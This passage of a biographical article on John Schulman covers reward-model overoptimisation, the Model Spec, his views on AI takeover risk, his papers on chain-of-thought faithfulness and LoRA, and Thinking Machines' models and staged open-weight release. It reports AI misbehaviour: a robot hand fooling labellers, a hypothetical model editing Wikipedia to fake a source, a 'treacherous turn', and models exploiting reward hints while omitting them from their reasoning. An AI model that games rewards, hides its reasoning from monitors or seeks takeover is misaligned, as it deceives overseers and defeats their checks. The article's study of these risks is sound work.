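InstructGPT relied on a KL penalty to limit this problem, but Gao and colleagues found that, for a given distance from the original policy, the penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings. Based on their formula, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and retraining the reward model would probably work better. If β stays constant, splitting the same distance d into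 k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score.

The experiment left out two dangers. The first is that human labellers can be wrong, whereas the gold model was right by definition. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand learned to fool labellers by only appearing to grasp a ball. The second is that a more capable policy might deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the policies in the experiment were too weak to do. The authors warned that their laws could break down if that happened.

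Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the effect of the amount of data, which had been missing, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. So ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and going further risks overoptimisation. They expect the problem to get worse with long-running agents.

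### Post-training, the Model Spec and the safety committee

According to his biography at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT and co-led OpenAI's post-training team from 2022 to 2024. The team developed the models for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's paying developers. By May 2024 the latest GPT-4 rated about 100 Elo points above the original, which means people would prefer its answers about 64% of the time. Schulman told Patel that most of this gain came from post-training, through better data, more data, and repeated cycles of releasing a model and learning from its use.

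That month OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which describes how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave. Schulman said the drafters considered four parties whose wishes may conflict: the user, the developer whose app the user is in, OpenAI, and the rest of humanity. Their rough rule was that a model should follow the instructions of users and developers without being paternalistic, unless this harms other people. They included many hard cases because they wanted something people could act on, not "a bunch of nice sounding principles". He also guessed that a fairly long document could capture most of what a reward model learns from a large set of human comparisons.

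He said "we" when he spoke about all this, and his Stanford biography lists better written specifications among his research interests. He very probably helped write the Model Spec, but neither source shows how much he contributed.

In May 2024 Schulman also took on a wider role as head of alignment science, according to a source in Axios's *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" work on the long-term safety of AI, resigned that month, and Leike publicly criticised the company for not supporting the team. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it. On 28 May OpenAI named Schulman to a new Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards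 and make recommendations to the board. He left the company in August.

### Views on risk in 2023 and 2024

Schulman distinguished two kinds of danger when he spoke to Manke in 2023. The first was misuse. He thought GPT-4 without safeguards could cause a lot of problems by helping with scams or giving people harmful ideas, though it did not threaten humanity's existence. The second was a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with its own goals waits until it is powerful enough and then tries to take over. He wanted to be very careful about this but considered it "quite unlikely", because models learned only to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of. He reasoned that they had no long-term goals and so no reason to want to change anything in the outside world. He found arguments that they might be dangerous anyway "a little far-fetched".

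This argument depended on how developers trained models at the time. They now routinely use RL to train models on long tasks with tools. An agent that spends hours writing and running software has to pursue a goal over many steps and change things outside the conversation. This removes the reason Schulman gave for thinking a takeover unlikely, though it does not make one likely.

The argument already had a gap in 2023, which the WebGPT paper he co-wrote had pointed out. Nakano and colleagues noted that if their model could fill in web forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that RL would probably reinforce this if the model stumbled on it. Training that rewarded only approval of a single message could therefore still give a model an incentive to alter the world. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so the team judged the risk very low.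 They argued that the burden of proving web access safe should grow as models became more capable.

By May 2024 Schulman himself expected models to be trained on long tasks, and he qualified his view. He told Patel that RLHF still felt "very safe", but that a model carrying out a long series of actions with tools might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" to get its result. He found it hard to see why a model would take over the world to write an app, but an instruction as open as "make money" worried him more. He wanted developers to test models during training for misbehaviour and sudden jumps in ability once the models became good at long tasks.

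He did not expect AGI within a year but thought two or three years was possible, and guessed that AI would replace him in his own job in about five. If AGI came much sooner than expected, he said, developers should slow down, perhaps by not training a smarter model or by limiting how widely they deployed the one they had. The leading companies would have to agree on limits, since otherwise each would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead. He thought an agreement was feasible because so few organisations could afford to train the largest models, though he wasn't sure how long it would hold. Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman replied. He hoped to avoid the situation through a series of small releases, each with safety improvements to match its new abilities.

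## Why did he leave OpenAI, and what has he done since?

Schulman announced in August 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his statement on X, in which he said he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", that its leaders had been very committed to investing in that research, and that his decision was personal.

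Others who left OpenAI that year gave different reasons. Jan Leike, who also joined Anthropic, said when he resigned in May that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on readiness for AGI, wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Schulman and Leike disagreed about how well OpenAI supported alignment research, but they may have had different periods in mind, since Schulman took over as head of alignment science only around the time Leike left.

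### Anthropic

The Stanford HAI profile, which dates from his time at Anthropic, lists scalable oversight among his interests. This is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. One approach is to read the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. If it shows what led to the answer, a reader might spot a bad plan before the model carries it out.

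Schulman co-authored "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), in which Yanda Chen and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science team tested that assumption. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

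The team also used RL to train a model in six settings where hints pointed to wrong answers that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This suggests that people could miss reward hacking if they relied on reading transcripts. However, a model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, so its reasoning may be more revealing on tasks too hard to do without written steps.

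A second paper with Anthropic researchers came out in October 2025, eight months after he left the company. Schulman is the fourth of five authors and is listed under Thinking Machines. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for flaws in model specifications by generating more than 300,000 user queries that each bring two legitimate principles into conflict. For example, a question about charging different prices in rich and poor regions brings business effectiveness into conflict with social equity.

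Zhang and colleagues put the queries to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored how far each answer favoured either value, and found significant disagreement in over 70,000 cases. They report that violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in high-disagreement scenarios. Some of the specification's principles contradicted each other, some were open to several readings, and some were too vague to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

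In 2024 Schulman had guessed that a fairly long document could capture most of what a reward model learns from human comparisons. Thousands of contradictions and ambiguities suggest that such a document is hard to write, although the method shows drafters which places to fix. The researchers designed the queries to cause conflict, so the counts don't indicate how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

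### Thinking Machines Lab

Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, about six months after announcing that he would join. Goldman reported that he was joining a startup, not yet publicly named, run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It was unclear why he had left Anthropic so soon, and he did not reply to Goldman's request for comment.

Murati announced the company, Thinking Machines Lab, later that month. Its six co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. *Thinking Machines*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, lists Murati as chief executive, Schulman as chief scientist and Barret Zoph as chief technology officer, along with Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. The company raised $2 billion in mid-2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion, before releasing a product.

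Half of the co-founders left within a year. Veeravalli writes in *Thinking Machines Lab* that Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and that Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph, Metz and a colleague had reportedly told Murati that they were unhappy with the company's direction and wanted Zoph to have the final say on technical decisions. Murati dismissed Zoph and made Soumith Chintala chief technology officer. Schulman was still chief scientist when Patel interviewed him in September 2026.

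### LoRA Without Regret

Schulman's main published work at Thinking Machines is about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and needs far more memory than running the model does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Researchers disagreed about how much quality this sacrifices. Schulman and others at the company examined the question in *LoRA Without Regret*, published on its research blog, *Connectionism*, on 29 September 2025.

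Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the adapter's rank. With r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, and with r = 1 they hold 8,192. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the original model. The team set the constant α to 32.

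Dividing by r keeps the first updates the same size at every rank. The product BA is a sum of r terms with the same expected first update, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the team worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

The team compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates (step sizes) for each. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and a formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8. Someone who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning will therefore train the adapter too slowly and may wrongly blame LoRA. Schulman and his colleagues could not explain the ratio. Their tentative theory predicts that it equals the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096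 and an α of 32, but the measured ratio stayed near 10 regardless of width.

Where the adapters go also matters. Hu and colleagues had recommended adding them only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The Thinking Machines team got much better results by also adding them to the other main layers, called MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters. Adapter size doesn't explain the difference, because on an 8-billion-parameter model, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion.

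With these settings, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the model learned from small or medium-sized sets of example answers. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept up at first, then kept learning but more slowly as they ran out of capacity. Baseten (2025), an AI infrastructure company, saw the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind, while those of rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning. In some tests, very large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

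The most striking result was in reinforcement learning. When Schulman's team trained models on math problems with a policy gradient method similar to GRPO, LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, to within the noise of the runs.

Their explanation is that RL gives a model very little information to store. A policy gradient update is the advantage multiplied by a direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. The program can calculate that direction from the model and its answer without knowing whether the answer is right, so only the advantage contains information about the reward. For an answer marked right or wrong, that is at most about one bit.

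In one experiment, the model practised on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

The rank-1 adapter for that model had about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits. Learning to imitate written answers requires much more capacity, because every token carries information. At roughly one bit per token, memorising 320,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would require up to 320 million bits.

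The argument sets an upper limit on what the adapter must store, but it doesn't guarantee that training can find a good rank-1 solution. The evidence for that comes from experiments, which cover only mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team repeated the result on a larger and harder set of problems, where the models trained with LoRA also learned to backtrack and check their work. They calculated that DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, the RL-only forerunner of R1, on 5.3 million answers, and predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results. They also cautioned that the one-bit limit may not hold for other kinds of RL, such as methods that train an agent to predict its surroundings.

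LoRA also takes less computation. Training a matrix fully takes three multiplications that need about equal computation, one to run the model and two to calculate gradients. LoRA replaces one of the gradient calculations with much smaller ones, so each pass takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation that full training needs. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments with free software, gives the figure as about 67%.

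### Tinker

The company had a commercial reason to study LoRA. Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, noted that the post came out in the same week as Tinker, the company's first product. Tinker is a fine-tuning service built on LoRA. Customers write the training program and choose the data and the reward, and Tinker runs the program on the company's machines. Because LoRA's adapters leave the base model unchanged, many customers can share one copy of it.

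Early results fit the claims in the post. Veeravalli reports that a Princeton group used Tinker to train a model for mathematics that scored 88.1% on the MiniF2F benchmark, matching the result of full fine-tuning. A Stanford group used RL to raise a model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15% to 50%.

### Inkling and the case for customisable AI

At first, Tinker's customers could only fine-tune other developers' models. Thinking Machines released its own model in July 2026. *Inkling* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The company acknowledged that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today" and presented it as a good base for customisation. In a demonstration, Inkling used Tinker to fine-tune itself to write without the letter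 "e".

Three more models followed. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) claims performance comparable to Inkling's at about a quarter of the size. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a second-generation model trained with RL on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of these, an AI grader judged both the model's approach and whether its code passed the tests. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) covers a much smaller model that passes data through some of its layers three times to get more out of the same parameters.

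| Model | Date in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | Open |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | Open |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Closed at launch |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | about 26 billion | 3 billion | Open |

In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the model 31 points on its general index, 18 more than its predecessor, Inkling-Small. That would make it the best open-weight model from outside China once its weights were public. It used about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small. Its hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, mostly because it declined to answer more often, while its accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%.

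The company planned to publish the weights the week after launch, once outside safety testing was complete. Its announcement and the Artificial Analysis report are both from launch day, so they don't show whether it kept to the plan.

Thinking Machines gave its reasons for this strategy in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company published the essay under its own name, so the arguments are not necessarily Schulman's. The first is Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. Much useful knowledge is local, unwritten and constantly changing, like a shopkeeper's sense of what to put on display, so no central model can gather it all. Mathematics and chess are exceptions, because their goals are fixed and nothing relevant is hidden.

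The second argument, about values, is that if a handful of companies decide how AI behaves, whoever takes control of those companies gains great power, and "a single alignment spec suppresses creativity and diversity". The company also holds that values need to be in a model's weights, because a prompt changes the model's surface behaviour but not its deeper tendencies.

The first argument is a good reason to give AI access to local knowledge, but not necessarily to retrain it. A shopkeeper could instead give a central model the shop's records and correct it along the way. The claim about prompts would answer this objection if true, but the essay offers no experiment to support it. Fine-tuning also lets people train harmful values into a model or strip out its safeguards, and the company concedes that anyone who can change a model deeply can make it harmful.

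Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) addresses this danger. A developer cannot take back published weights, so the company proposes to widen access in stages, for instance from a monitored service to hosted fine-tuning to open weights. At each stage it would assess whether the model is safe and whether defenders are ready for it. Before releasing Inkling, the company ran its own tests, fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst abilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. Two of these were FAR.AI, which tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which tested it for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

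That standard is reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but if every developer compares its model with those already published, a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in risk. The company itself says that such a comparison is not enough on its own. Inkling 2 Small, which was closed at first, was an early trial of the staged approach, although a week gives defenders little time to learn from it. In August the company also began offering safety researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits (Thinking Machines, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

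### How close is automated AI research?

In September 2026, Patel asked Schulman what technical obstacle would most likely be the reason if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Schulman answered that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but the areas where it has worse judgment or can't check its own work well enough still hold everything back. He said people are amazed by a new model and call it AGI, and after a month or so "it starts to feel dumb". He thought this cycle might repeat more times than people expect, though he found it hard to predict how many. He also said that a model may write far more code than a person, but that this doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

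His company's results two months later partly support him. In the Thinking Machines announcement, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54 out of 69 problems in speeding up low-level code for AI chips, work that a program can check automatically, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63. On PostTrainBench, in which an agent post-trains a small model, Inkling 2 Small scored 31.9%, and the best of the four models compared scored 36.8%.

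But the weaknesses he named may be shrinking quickly. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Small considers changes carefully and checks its work unprompted, which makes it easier to use than Inkling. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it scored 25% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, up from 5% for Inkling-Small, which was released about three months earlier.
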